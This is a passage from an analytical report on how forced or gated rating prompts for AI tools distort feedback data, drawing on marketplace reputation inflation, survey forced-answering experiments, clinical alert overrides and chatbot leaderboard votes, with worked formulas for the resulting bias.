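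To compare ratings with success rates properly, researchers would need a considered rating for every text. The first Siegen study used a gate to try to collect these ratings.

### Rising scores on online marketplaces

A high score can also feel safer to give than a low one, because it upsets nobody and needs no defence. The strongest evidence for this comes from a large online marketplace where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that the share of contracts with a five-star rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years. The platform strongly encouraged employers to rate workers but didn't require it, and about 82% did.

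Workers might have improved, so the researchers looked for signs of satisfaction other than the stars. They trained a model on early reviews to predict the star rating from the text, then applied it to later reviews. The predicted ratings rose much less than the real ones, which suggests that more than half of the increase came from lower standards. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. The size of the effect depends on the method. An earlier version of the research, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), attributed at least 35–45% of the rise to lower standards. The journal version of *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) attributes "much" of the rise to them and documents rising ratings in four other marketplaces.

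For ten months the platform also asked employers for a private rating that neither the worker nor other employers would see. Private scores fell during this period while public scores for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire a worker again, 28.4% publicly gave that worker four stars or more. Hardly anyone did the opposite. A draft of *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) describes surveys by the platform in which some employers said they feared retaliation and others said they did not want to harm the worker.

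The platform then began showing future employers an average of each worker's private scores. Workers generally couldn't tell who had given which score, so they could hardly retaliate, but a bad score could now make it harder for them to find work. Private scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written reviews changed little. This suggests that employers were reluctant to harm workers. Filippas and colleagues argue that such reluctance reinforces itself, because once most workers have five stars, four looks like a warning, and employers become less willing to give it.

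Most of this mechanism is missing when people rate software. A chatbot doesn't lose work after a bad score, and users usually can't see what others have given, so no public average pushes them to raise their own scores. Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation in impersonal settings, such as product ratings on Amazon. Users may still be reluctant to give low scores when they know the people behind a tool, such as a lecturer who built the tutor for a course or staff who built their own company's assistant. People may also bring the habit of giving top scores from other services. Nearly 90% of UberX trips in Chicago in early 2017 received five stars, and passengers who have learned that four stars is an insult may rate a chatbot the same way, though none of the marketplace data tests this.

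Even where the reluctance does carry over, it produces a different kind of error from reflexive rating. The employers who publicly gave four stars to someone they would never rehire had judged the work, and they gave their real opinion when asked privately. Chloe had also made a judgment, since she thought the hint deserved a 4. Ada never read the hint, so she would have no opinion of it to give even if asked privately.

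## Skipping the prompt or leaving the tool

Some users avoid the rating prompt, as students in Siegen did by reloading the page. The harm from a skipped rating depends on why the user skipped it, and the logs seldom record the reason.

### How a reload defeats a gate

*Evaluating the Application of Large Language Models to Generate Feedback* doesn't explain why reloading worked in Tutor Kai, but a common way of building web applications would create this loophole:

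1. The user submits a question or a program. The server sends it to the model, saves the output in a database and passes it to the browser.
2. Code in the open page displays the output and the rating prompt, and disables the submit button. Only the page's temporary memory holds the information that a rating is due.
3. The user reloads. The browser discards that memory and asks the server for the page again.
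4. The server sends a fresh copy, perhaps with the saved output. Nothing in the database marks a rating as due, so the submit button works.

If a user reloads the tool to skip the prompt, the output stays in the database with an empty rating field. A developer can prevent this by recording on the server that a rating is due and refusing new requests from that account until the user submits it. Reloading then brings the prompt back.

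Clinical software offers some evidence on prompts that return after being dismissed. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* examined an alert that interrupted healthcare providers, who could complete it or postpone it. Postponing saved them no time, partly because the alert came back. The paper suggests waiting longer before repeating the alert, or showing it at most two or three times per visit. It doesn't recommend switching the alert off, because providers responded far more to interruptions than to notices they could ignore.

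A rating prompt that keeps coming back would probably raise coverage too. But users who can no longer avoid it by reloading may click 7 just to dismiss it, and a developer can spot a missing rating more easily than an insincere one.

### What each way out leaves in the logs

| Way out | What a detailed log shows after the unrated output | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Reload | The same page loads again within seconds, then a new request follows | The page froze or the connection failed |
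| New session | The same account opens another tab or logs in again | The user took a break or changed device |
| Abandoned task | No further activity on that task | The user solved the problem, gave up or ran out of time |
| Switch to another tool | No further activity, or a long gap and then a heavily changed program | The user worked on the problem alone |

A developer who stores only outputs and ratings sees the same missing rating in all four cases. Telling them apart requires a record of page loads and sessions, and even then, a returning user looks like a new one if the tool has no accounts. If a chatbot user deletes the conversation, the record of the unrated output may be deleted too.

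Switching to another tool is the hardest response to detect, because the evidence is on somebody else's server. Jacobs and Jaschke couldn't rule out outside help in their own study. They think a tutor would have to be as pleasant to program in as Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, to keep students from working elsewhere.

*Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* makes a similar distinction among eleven workarounds used by hospital staff, some within the record system and some that bypass it. One of those within the system was closing pop-ups without reading them. The researchers never saw this while observing staff, but two nurses and three physicians mentioned it in interviews. "At a certain point, you don't even read what the pop-up says," one nurse explained. A log would record that as an ordinary click on the close button, so asking a few users how they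 deal with a prompt can reveal more than the data it generates.

### When missing ratings bias the average

Ratings are missing at random if, among cases that look alike in the recorded data, the chance of a gap doesn't depend on the score the user would have given. If it does depend on that score, the ratings are missing not at random. Let *Y* be the score a user would give with attention, *X* the recorded circumstances, such as the task and the time of day, and *R* = 1 if the tool stores a rating. Ratings are missing at random when

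P(*R* = 1 | *X*, *Y*) = P(*R* = 1 | *X*)

The name is misleading, because the gaps can follow a strict pattern as long as *X* accounts for it.

Suppose Farah receives ten answers from a chatbot. Six deserve a 6 and four deserve a 2, so the true average is 4.4. She reloads the page whenever an answer is bad instead of rating it, so the tool stores six 6s and reports an average of 6.0. Her ratings are missing not at random, because she skips only the low ones. The developer can't correct the average from the stored scores, because they don't show that the 2s are missing.

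Gus skips the prompt when he is in a hurry. On a quiet afternoon, he receives ten answers that deserve an average rating of 5. The night before a deadline, he asks harder questions and receives ten answers that deserve an average of 4. He rates nine answers from the afternoon and three from the night, and he doesn't choose which to skip based on their quality. If the answers he rates are typical of each day, his stored average is 4.75 instead of the true 4.5. The developer can correct this by averaging each day's ratings separately and giving the two days equal weight, since Gus received ten answers on each. If both sets of answers had been equally good, his skipping would have lost some data but caused no bias.

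Farah and Gus both have 60% coverage, so the developer can't tell them apart by coverage. The difference also depends on what the tool records. Without timestamps, the developer couldn't separate Gus's two days, and his ratings would also be missing not at random.

Real survey respondents have behaved like Farah. Quirk's, a market research magazine, describes experiments by Burke, Inc. and SPSS MR with a questionnaire about an idea for interactive television. People with little interest in the idea were far more likely to quit the long version than the short one, so average interest among those who finished the long version was significantly higher. They quit because of the questionnaire's length rather than a gate, but a tiresome rating prompt could bias an average the same way if unhappy users have less patience with it.

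Unhappy users may also take longer to form an opinion. In *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026), students could mark each piece of AI feedback as Good or Poor, but cast only 45 votes. They voted Good when the feedback first appeared, but voted Poor only after a few submissions. A student who gave up after one useless message would therefore have left no complaint, while a satisfied student would already have voted. So few votes are weak evidence, but they suggest that users who must rate feedback before their next submission may do so too early to record disappointment.

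### Compulsory questions in surveys

Online surveys provide the best experiments on whether compulsion drives people away. The largest effect comes from *Forced‐response in online surveys* (Stieger, Reips and Voracek, 2007), a study on a University of Vienna student server, which found that compulsory questions greatly increased dropout. Décieux and colleagues give the dropout rates as 64.1% with compulsion and 18.6% without. Stieger and his co-authors call the study a quasi-experiment, a comparison without full random assignment, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

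Men and women also dropped out at different rates when they could skip questions, but this difference disappeared when they had to answer. A compulsory prompt can therefore change which people are counted in an average rating, as well as how many.

Décieux and colleagues' own experiment, with the 625 German students described earlier, did use random assignment. But about 16% of respondents quit at a block of 11 questions before random assignment, so the least patient never reached the test.

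| | Free to skip | Forced | Forced, with a refusal option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 219 | 205 | 201 |
| Quit the survey | 13.7% | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Admitted answering dishonestly | 20.7% | 24.3% | 13.0% |
| Failed an attention check | 12.5% | 9.5% | 11.6% |

The differences in dropout were not statistically significant. The free and forced groups differed by 0.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly −6 to +7), so the experiment rules out an effect as large as the Viennese one but not a moderate one.

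Admissions of dishonesty did differ significantly across the three groups, which Décieux and colleagues take as evidence that compulsion makes people fake answers. But most of the difference comes from the low figure in the group with a refusal option. The gap between the free and forced groups is only 3.6 points, which could easily be chance. The result is better evidence for offering a visible way to decline than against compulsion itself. Students in the free group could also skip questions, but nobody had told them so. Décieux and colleagues suspect that many students are so used to compulsory questions that they answer everything automatically.

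The attention checks were instructions hidden among the questions, such as a request to click "partially agree". Forcing students to answer did not significantly change how many failed these checks. But the survey was about the students' love lives, and 81% of them found it interesting or very interesting. A prompt to rate the latest programming hint has no such appeal, and Décieux and colleagues say that a duller topic might give different results.

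### The 35% dropout figure

In Décieux and colleagues' study, 35% of the students who tried to skip a question and got the error page went on to quit, compared with 9% of those who weren't "really" forced. This comparison doesn't show that getting the error page almost quadruples dropout.

The 35% is 28 of the 80 students in the forced group who tried to skip. The 9% is 31 of 344 students, counting the whole free group and the 125 students in the forced group who never tried to skip. Random assignment made the original groups comparable, but this regrouping splits the forced group by what students did afterwards, separating those who were content to answer every question from those who weren't. People who dislike some of the questions are more likely to quit whether or not they have to answer them.

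A fair comparison would compare the 80 with the roughly 79 students in the free group who also skipped a question. The paper doesn't report how many of those 79 quit, but its other figures allow an estimate. The forced group lost 29 students, so only one of the 125 who never tried to skip can have quit. Students who never tried to skip had the same experience in both groups, so they should have quit at about the same rate, which would account for about one of the 30 dropouts in the free group. The other 29 would then come from the 79 who skipped, a rate of about 37%.

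On this estimate, students who wanted to skip something were about as likely to quit when the survey let them skip it as when it didn't. The numbers are small and could hide a real effect, but they don't support the idea that the error page caused the 35%. The questions probably mattered more. Nearly half of the 28 quit when asked either what they would change about their partner or about venereal disease.

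### Telling people about the rule in advance

The same research group later ran an experiment in which all participants knew whether they could skip questions. Sischka, Décieux and colleagues (2020) report in *The Impact of Forced Answering and Reactance on Answering Behavior* that forced answering increased reactance and dropout and shortened the answers to open questions. Sischka's 2017 conference materials, *The influence of Forced Answering on response behavior in Online Surveys*, give detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment. In that experiment, 914 students received a questionnaire on partnership and sexuality. The instructions told one group that they had to answer every question and the other that they could skip questions.

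At any given point, students who were compelled were 1.47 times as likely to quit as those who were not. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.02 to 2.11, so compulsion could have had a negligible effect or about doubled the rate of quitting.

The evidence that reactance caused the extra dropout is weaker. Students rated statements such as "The questionnaire made me angry" from 1 to 5, and requiring answers raised the average by about 0.1 points. Angrier students were more likely to have quit, but the researchers measured anger after people had quit, so the decision to quit may have partly caused the anger. Even if the anger came first, the increase in anger from required answers raised the odds of quitting by only 13%. Most of the extra dropout had another cause, perhaps reluctance to answer a particular question.

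Compulsion also affected the answers to an open question. About 3.6% of the forced group's answers were meaningless, compared with 0.8% of the free group's, and the average length was 54 characters rather than 74. Students with nothing to say could leave the box blank in the free group but had to type something in the forced group. This would lower the average even if everyone else wrote the same answers either way, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that compulsion makes a person write less. A compulsory comment box under a chatbot's answer would collect the same kind of filler.

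Self-reported dishonesty showed no such effect. In *Getting to the Bottom of Response Behavior When Using Forced Answering*, Décieux, Mergener and colleagues (2017) found a correlation of 0.00 between dishonesty and forced answering. Their slides still list "increased faking behavior" as an effect of forced answering because of a small indirect path through reactance.

### Paid panels and polite reminders

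Experiments with survey panels, whose members earn points or other rewards for finishing questionnaires, have found no effect of compulsory questions on dropout. In *Designing web surveys in marketing research*, Albaum, Roster and colleagues (2010) tested compulsory questions on innocuous topics with a general US population and found no evidence that they lowered completion, with or without a "prefer not to answer" option. A later panel experiment by some of the same researchers in the United States and Hong Kong also varied how sensitive the topic was, and again found no effect.

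The rewards may explain why these results differ from those of the student experiments, since only the panel members lose a reward by quitting. By that reasoning, people who need an AI tool's answers would probably tolerate a rating gate, especially if their employer or university provides no alternative. Someone who already has another chatbot open can leave without losing anything. None of the survey experiments tested a question that returned after every task, so their dropout rates can't predict how many users a rating gate would drive away.

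A soft gate avoids most of this risk. Ghassim (2025), in *The Effects of Interactive Requests on the Quantity and Quality*, tested reminders on 32,319 people in ten countries. Half saw a message if they tried to leave a question blank, but could still confirm that they wanted to continue. On four of the six questions, the reminder prevented about a fifth of the skips. It worked better when the question had no "I don't know" option, preventing up to 47%. The number of skips prevented was still small, because only 2.7% of people skipped the typical question without a reminder. Nearly everyone skips voluntary ratings, so a reminder could perform quite differently there.

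Ghassim also concludes that reminders don't reduce the quality of answers, because the share of people who correctly said where the International Monetary Fund has its headquarters didn't change. But this was one of the two questions on which the reminder had no significant effect on skipping. The reminder can have added only a few answers, so accuracy would hardly have changed even if all of them were guesses. The other five questions asked about interests and opinions, which have no correct answer.

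### Clinical alerts that demand a reason

Hospital prescribing software has required busy doctors to answer questions for over two decades. When a doctor orders a drug that may react badly with another, the software displays an alert, and the doctor can cancel the order or override the warning. Some systems require a reason for the override. Users must enter this reason before they can continue working, as with a forced rating, but it justifies a decision instead of scoring an output.

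TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises a review in which Yale University researchers examined 32 articles. They define a hard stop as an alert that prevents an action or allows it only with a third party's permission. If the doctor must enter a reason to proceed but any reason will do, they call the alert a soft stop. Hard stops worked better than soft stops in three of the four studies that compared them. The fourth, on reminders to renew orders for restraining patients, found no difference.

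Blocking can also do harm. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, describes a trial of a near-hard stop meant to keep doctors from prescribing two drugs together. The stop prevented this much more effectively than a milder warning, but the researchers ended the trial because it delayed treatment that several patients needed.

These results are about preventing an action, which a hard stop can do without any cooperation from the doctor. Getting accurate information is harder. Of the ten studies in the Yale review that covered users' experience, three found that hard stops were poorly accepted, and all three described ways round them:

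- A note template required doctors to state the purpose of chemotherapy. They recorded it no more often than before, and some said they avoided the template because of the requirement.
- The authors of another study suspected that users were entering false values to stay below the threshold that triggered the alert.
- Many doctors took the quickest route through a compulsory pain assessment, even when this produced inaccurate and contradictory records.

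The chemotherapy case resembles switching to another tool, and the pain assessment resembles clicking the top score. The false values have an equivalent in forced ratings only if the tool asks about certain outputs and not others, because users could then learn what triggers the prompt.

The reasons doctors enter are often useless. *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2007) covers 291,890 overrides at six US veterans' medical centres. Doctors had to type a reason whenever they overrode a critical alert, but 53% of the reasons were blank. The software may have accepted the space bar or the Enter key. Two raters with pharmacy training judged a reason useful if it showed that the doctor knew about the interaction and had taken steps to limit the harm. Only 20% of the critical overrides met this standard, or about 43% of those with any text. Some reasons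 were sarcastic, according to *Doctors override automated alerts on potential drug interactions*, a US government summary of the study.

The software also created records that no doctor had intended. If an order triggered several alerts and at least one was critical, the software asked for one comment and attached it to every alert. An AI tool that asks for one rating per conversation and stores it with every answer would have the same fault.

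Making people choose a reason from a menu prevents blank fields, but the answers can still be uninformative. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, analysed 4.2 million overrides at two hospitals in Riyadh, where doctors had to choose a reason from a list. The most common choice, at 43.4%, was "Physician Approved Override", which records only that the doctor overrode the alert. Another 37.7% of the records read "No Overridden Reason Selected". Together, these two entries make up 81% of the data and give no reason for the override. Doctors could also type a reason, and did so 13,461 times, but 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

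Two clinical pharmacists checked a sample of 307 overrides against the medical records and judged 79% of them appropriate, so the overrides don't show that the doctors were careless with their patients. Most of the alerts were about duplicate drugs, and ordering one dose as several tablets of different strengths could set off more than one alert. Doctors were often right to dismiss them and had little reason to explain why. Similarly, a meaningless 7 from a user who is tired of the prompt is not evidence that the chatbot's answer was bad.

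A sensible-looking reason also doesn't prove that the decision was sound. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs*, the most common reason given for 496 overrides in primary care was "will monitor as recommended" (43.9%), yet reviewers judged 158 of the overrides (32%) inappropriate. Doctors chose "other" 98 times but explained their reason only 18 of those times.

Some alerts seem to get considered answers. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied one that recommended blood pressure drugs for patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode more than half of the alerts, mostly saying they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. The paper concludes that they had read the recommendation and had good clinical reasons to wait. But when doctors accepted the drug order that the alert had ticked by default, they signed it only about a third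 of the time. The paper attributes this to doctors changing their minds. They may instead have left the box ticked because that was the quickest way to close the alert, and the log would look the same either way.

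## Forced choices between two AI answers

Some tools show two answers to the same request and ask the user which is better. This prompt has no top score, so a user who only wants to get past it clicks one of the answers, which is then counted as better even though it may not be. Random clicks hide real differences between the answers, and users who tend to click one side of the screen favor whichever answer appears there.

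### ChatGPT's two-answer prompt

At first, ChatGPT asked for comparisons when a user regenerated an answer. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports that in May 2023 the user could mark the new answer as better, worse or the same. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, 63% of whom had done this, but they sought out people who gave feedback, so the figure doesn't apply to users in general. By May 2024, ChatGPT could also ask users to choose between two answers. In the forum thread *Incorrect use of UI/UX when choosing "Which response do you prefer?"*, one user had previously seen this prompt only after clicking thumbs-down and was surprised to get it after an ordinary message.

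The prompt's wording has varied. Posts on OpenAI's forum quote one version that said the choice "will help make ChatGPT better" (*Stupid Feature*) and another that told users they were "giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT" (*Give users an option to opt out of response selection*).

It is unclear whether ChatGPT has ever required users to choose between two answers. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes feedback as something users "choose to provide". It gives thumbs as the example and doesn't mention the two-answer prompt. Several users' posts describe the prompt as forced, but one of these also mentions skipping both answers, and none explains whether the user could type another message while the prompt was open. ChatGPT may have used a hard gate in some versions and a soft gate in others.

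A click made only to dismiss the prompt could also affect privacy. When a user gives feedback, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if they have opted out of training. The page doesn't specify whether choosing between two answers counts as feedback.

Google is clearer about AI Studio, its site for trying out and building with models. Google's *Feedback* policy says users may occasionally see two answers and a request to choose between them, and that feedback is "always voluntary". The policy doesn't describe how to dismiss the request.

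### What users report doing

The forum posts show that some people react in these ways, but they don't show how common those reactions are, and people who write complaints aren't a representative sample of users.

Some users click without comparing the answers. In *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, Young describes using ChatGPT on an iPad, where the narrow panes cut off both answers and reading them required scrolling sideways. When pressed for time, Young often skips both answers or picks one at random. *I like the way you had it before* expresses a preference for an older design in which clicking option 1 dismissed the prompt immediately. Clicking option 1 to dismiss the prompt is also reflexive, but it always favours the same position.

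Others avoid the choice. In *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a user reports deleting the chat whenever the prompt appears. Another, in the *Stupid Feature* thread, reloaded the page and regenerated the answer, and once hit the hourly message limit.

Leaving a forced choice distorts the data less directly than skipping a rating. Farah, the hypothetical user who skipped only bad answers, inflated the average by leaving out low scores. A user who deletes a two-answer chat removes a vote that could have gone either way. This biases the comparison only if the users who leave would have chosen differently from those who stay. For example, if hurried users prefer short answers and also tend to delete the chat, long answers will win too often.

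The main complaint in *Stupid Feature* is that the choice can be meaningless. In one case the two answers were practically the same, apart from a capital letter. In others, both were wrong. Arbitrary clicks between equally good answers do little harm, because they split about evenly. Two wrong answers are a worse problem for a developer who wants to know how good the tool is, because users may sincerely pick the less bad one, and the tool then records a win without recording that both failed.

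Faults in the interface can produce meaningless votes as well:

- One programmer found that clicking anywhere on an answer counted as a vote, which made it impossible to copy the code and test it before choosing. Another user of the same browser could copy the code normally.
- The author of *Enhancing ChatGPT Feedback Accuracy* had to compare a second reply with a first one that had failed to load.
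- In *Recent messages gone after the "i prefer this response"*, one of the two "answers" was a copy of the conversation from its beginning. The user got impatient, clicked it "for fun" and lost the later messages.

### How random clicks shrink a win rate

Suppose a share *p* of users would prefer model A's answer to model B's if they read both. If a share *c* of all clicks is random, half of those clicks go to A, and the tool records a win rate of

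(1 − *c*)*p* + *c*/2

For example, let *p* be 0.70 and *c* be 0.20. Out of 100 users, 80 read the answers and 56 of them choose A. The other 20 click at random and give A about 10 more votes, so A's recorded win rate is about 66%.

Many leaderboards convert win rates to Elo, a rating scale from chess. A 400-point lead on this scale means odds of about 10 to 1, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains. A model with win rate *w* leads by 400 × log₁₀(*w* / (1 − *w*)) points, so the random clicks reduce A's lead from about 147 points to 115.

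A still wins, because random clicks pull the result towards 50% but not past it. But a team would need almost 1.6 times as many votes to detect A's advantage with the same confidence. The team might also decide that a real improvement is too small to justify the cost of the new model.

Now suppose the careless users always click the left-hand answer. If the tool randomises the positions, A is on the left half the time and gets half of those clicks, so the formula is the same. If A is always on the left, it gets all of them, and its win rate is (1 − *c*)*p* + *c*. If A is always on the right, it gets none, and its win rate is (1 − *c*)*p*. The table shows the win rates for a model that attentive users prefer 70% of the time.

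| Share of careless clicks | Random clicks, or always left with randomised positions | Always left, A on the left | Always left, A on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% (147 points) | 70% (147 points) | 70% (147 points) |
| 10% | 68% (131 points) | 73% (173 points) | 63% (92 points) |
| 20% | 66% (115 points) | 76% (200 points) | 56% (42 points) |
| 40% | 62% (85 points) | 82% (263 points) | 42% (−56 points) |

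If each model's answer always appears in the same position, the better model can lose. In this example, that happens once more than about 29% of clicks are careless. The threshold is lower when the two models are closer in quality.

Even with randomised positions, a ranking can still be wrong if some comparisons get more careless clicks than others. Suppose attentive users prefer model X to a baseline 70% of the time, and model Y to the same baseline 72% of the time. Y writes long answers, so 20% of users click at random instead of reading them, compared with 5% for X. The tool then records 69% for X and 67.6% for Y, ranking X higher even though Y did better among attentive users.

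### Votes on a public leaderboard

The best-known collection of such choices comes from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes its main mode, in which a visitor writes a prompt and reads answers from two anonymous models. Four buttons let the visitor pick either answer, declare a tie or reject both as bad. The site then reveals the models' names.

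The reveal gives visitors a reason to vote but doesn't force them to. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains that the chat continues with the same two models until the visitor votes, so visitors can keep asking questions without ever voting. Most visitors don't vote on every comparison. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 3 million votes and tens of millions of pairings.

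According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the models' names are revealed don't affect the rankings, which keeps visitors from voting for a brand they like. But any button reveals the names, so a curious visitor still has a reason to vote without reading the answers.

The extra buttons deal with the complaint about two equally bad answers. *RSI Arena* (2026), a voting site that ran for four days at an AI conference and online, offered the same choices. Of the 1,291 votes it accepted in its first stage, 159 were ties and 129 were "both are bad", together more than a fifth. A prompt with only two options would have forced those voters to name a winner or leave. But careless users can click the tie button too. Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, so a careless tie shrinks the win rate by as much as a random click does.

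Since March 2026 Arena has also run an experiment that more closely resembles ChatGPT's prompt. In 10% of direct chats, where a visitor talks to a single model, the site presents a battle between two randomly sampled models. Visitors can skip the vote, so this is a soft gate. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) announced on 12 May that these votes would count towards the rankings, and reported that they favoured the model on the left.

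People who came for one answer may be clicking the first one they see to carry on. They may also read the left-hand answer first, find it good enough and sincerely choose it. Arena doesn't report the size of the bias or any evidence on its cause. The preferred side can vary between interfaces. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people ranked four answers shown in random order and mildly favoured those further to the right.

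Arena corrects for the bias by adding a term for the left-hand advantage to its statistical model, but this can't restore the judgements that careless users never made. In the example where 20% of users always click left, A leads by 200 points when it is on the left and by 42 when it is on the right. A constant left-hand bonus of 79 points accounts for the difference and leaves an estimated lead of 121 points, compared with a true lead of 147.

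### How many careless votes it takes to change a ranking

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) simulated careless voting on Chatbot Arena. They took a public set of 55,000 votes on 64 models and treated the resulting ranking as correct. They then replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of the votes with random ones, as if apathetic users had cast them, and recalculated the ranks of three models.

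| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places, in opposite directions. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places at 5% but rose five at 10%, which suggests that chance was responsible. Random votes shrink the gaps between models on average, but a limited number of these votes won't split exactly evenly, and a few extra wins can lift a model past others with similar scores. The table gives one rank for each setting, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if the simulation were repeated.

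The three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the votes, so chance could have had a large effect on their results. By October 2024, the full site had already collected about 2 million votes, some 36 times as many as the public sample. With that many votes and the same number of models, chance errors would be about six times smaller. The five-place shifts therefore come from a small sample of 2024-era votes, and today's leaderboard may be much less sensitive.

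Votes that all favour one model do more damage. When Zhao and colleagues gave 10% of the votes to a chosen model, each of the three models tested rose by between 4 and 11 places. A careless user who always clicks the answer on the left doesn't have this effect, as long as the site randomises which model's answer appears there.

When two models are nearly tied, a few votes can decide which ranks higher, even if nobody votes carelessly. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests how rankings change when the votes with the most influence on the gap between two models are removed. Removing 0.003% of the votes, or one or two in a set of about 50,000, could change the top model on Chatbot Arena. Those votes were chosen for their influence, so the same number of random clicks would rarely have such an effect. But the result shows that first place can depend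 on far fewer votes than any plausible number of careless ones.

Other rankings hold up well because the models are further apart. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared how crowdworkers and experts chose between answers from six models. The two groups preferred opposite answers on 29.8% of the items, but their choices produced the same ranking. The paper estimates that the same amount of disagreement would have a 0.86 probability of changing a ranking of ten models. A comparison of two very different versions of a chatbot can therefore tolerate many more random clicks than a leaderboard with dozens of similar models.

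### Filtering out careless votes

Nobody had measured how many of Arena's users vote carelessly, so Zhao and colleagues chose the percentages for their simulation themselves. *RSI Arena* gives a rough idea for a much smaller site. It counted a vote only if the voter had enough time to read both answers, and it discarded every vote from browsers that mostly failed this check. In the first stage, 1,291 of 1,685 votes (77%) passed. In the second, which used different models, 91% passed, and voters passed 161 of 167 attention checks.

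The rejected share isn't the same as the share of random clicks. Some fast voters may have spotted an obvious mistake in one answer, and the browser rule also removes some votes that passed the time check, while someone who leaves the page open for a minute and then clicks at random can pass. Still, the share of suspicious votes can differ considerably from one round to the next, as the two stages show, so a developer shouldn't borrow a value of *c* from another site.

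Disagreement with other voters is a poor sign of carelessness, so a filter that removes dissenting votes can remove careful ones. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to assess answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear instructions and unlimited time, but they agreed very little, and on some criteria less than they would have by chance.

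The researchers suggest looking at each user's votes as a whole, since careful people who disagree about individual answers tend to agree more about which models are better. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) uses a similar idea, estimating each rater's reliability along with the quality of the items when ranking them. Both methods require knowing which votes came from the same person. The Arena data analysed in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* don't identify voters, so outside researchers can't apply either method to the data.

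Arena checks individual users for unusual voting patterns. *SciArena* (2025), a site for comparing AI answers to scientific questions, adopted the same procedure and counts public votes only from users who pass. Such a check can catch someone who keeps voting for one model, but it will seldom catch someone who clicks at random and votes only a few times.

Another approach is to ask for reasons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected preferences from recruited annotators in several countries and requested a written explanation for 28% of the choices. Auditors reviewed the explanations, and the study removed more than 350 annotators who failed multiple quality or performance checks. This works less well for a chatbot's ordinary users, who haven't agreed to evaluate anything and can't be retrained or dismissed. If the explanation were compulsory, many would probably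 type nonsense, as the doctors in Riyadh did when they overrode drug alerts.

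## How forced ratings change averages and comparisons

When people choose between two answers, careless clicks pull the win rate towards 50%. On a rating scale, reflexive ratings are mostly top scores, so they raise the average. Skipped ratings can move the average either way.

### The two parts of the error

Suppose a tool shows users 1,000 outputs and asks them to score each from 1 to 7. Users skip 260 and rate 740, but 185 of those ratings are 7s clicked without judging the output. If users had rated every output carefully, the 740 would have averaged 5, as would the 185 among them, and the skipped outputs would have averaged 4.5, for a true mean of 4.87. The recorded mean, from 555 sincere ratings that average 5 and 185 careless 7s, is 5.50, which is 0.63 too high. The numbers in this and the other worked examples are illustrative, not estimates from any deployment.

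To separate the two causes, let *K* be the top score, *c* the share of stored ratings that are reflexive, and *s* the share of outputs that users skipped.

1. Each reflexive click stores *K* in place of the score the output deserved. This raises the mean of the rated outputs by *c* × (*K* − true mean of the reflexively rated outputs).
2. The true mean of all outputs is (1 − *s*) × (true mean of rated outputs) + *s* × (true mean of skipped outputs). Subtracting this from the true mean of the rated outputs leaves *s* × (true mean of rated outputs − true mean of skipped outputs).

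Adding the two differences gives the whole error:

observed mean − true mean = *c*(*K* − true mean of reflexively rated outputs) + *s*(true mean of rated outputs − true mean of skipped outputs)

In the example, the first term, measurement error, is 0.25 × (7 − 5) = 0.50, and the second, selection bias, is 0.26 × (5 − 4.5) = 0.13.

The formula is exact only if every reflexive rating is a top score and every other rating is what the user thinks. Politeness or leniency would add a third error. If hurried users click something other than the top score, *K* becomes the average of their clicks. For example, if they click 4 on outputs that deserve a 5, the first term is −0.25.

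The first term is also larger for worse tools, because a 7 is further from the score they deserve. If a quarter of ratings are reflexive 7s, a tool that deserves a 6 gains 0.25 points and one that deserves a 3 gains 1 point.

The recorded mean can't show how large either term is. Even if nobody skipped anything, a mean of 5.5 could come from sincere ratings averaging 5.5, or from sincere ratings averaging 4 mixed with an equal number of reflexive 7s. *Evaluating the Application of Large Language Models to Generate Feedback* reports averages of 5.54 and 5.05 for the Siegen tutor, which are ambiguous in the same way.

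### When skipping lowers the average

The second term turns negative when the skipped outputs were better than the rated ones. This can happen with a gate on the next request, because a user whose problem is solved may not make another request. If the 260 skipped outputs deserved 5.5 instead of 4.5, the second term would be −0.13 and the total error would fall from 0.63 to 0.37.

The two errors can cancel. With 5% of ratings reflexive, the first term is 0.10, and the recorded mean is correct if the skipped outputs deserved about 5.4. In that case, removing the reflexive ratings would make the average less accurate.

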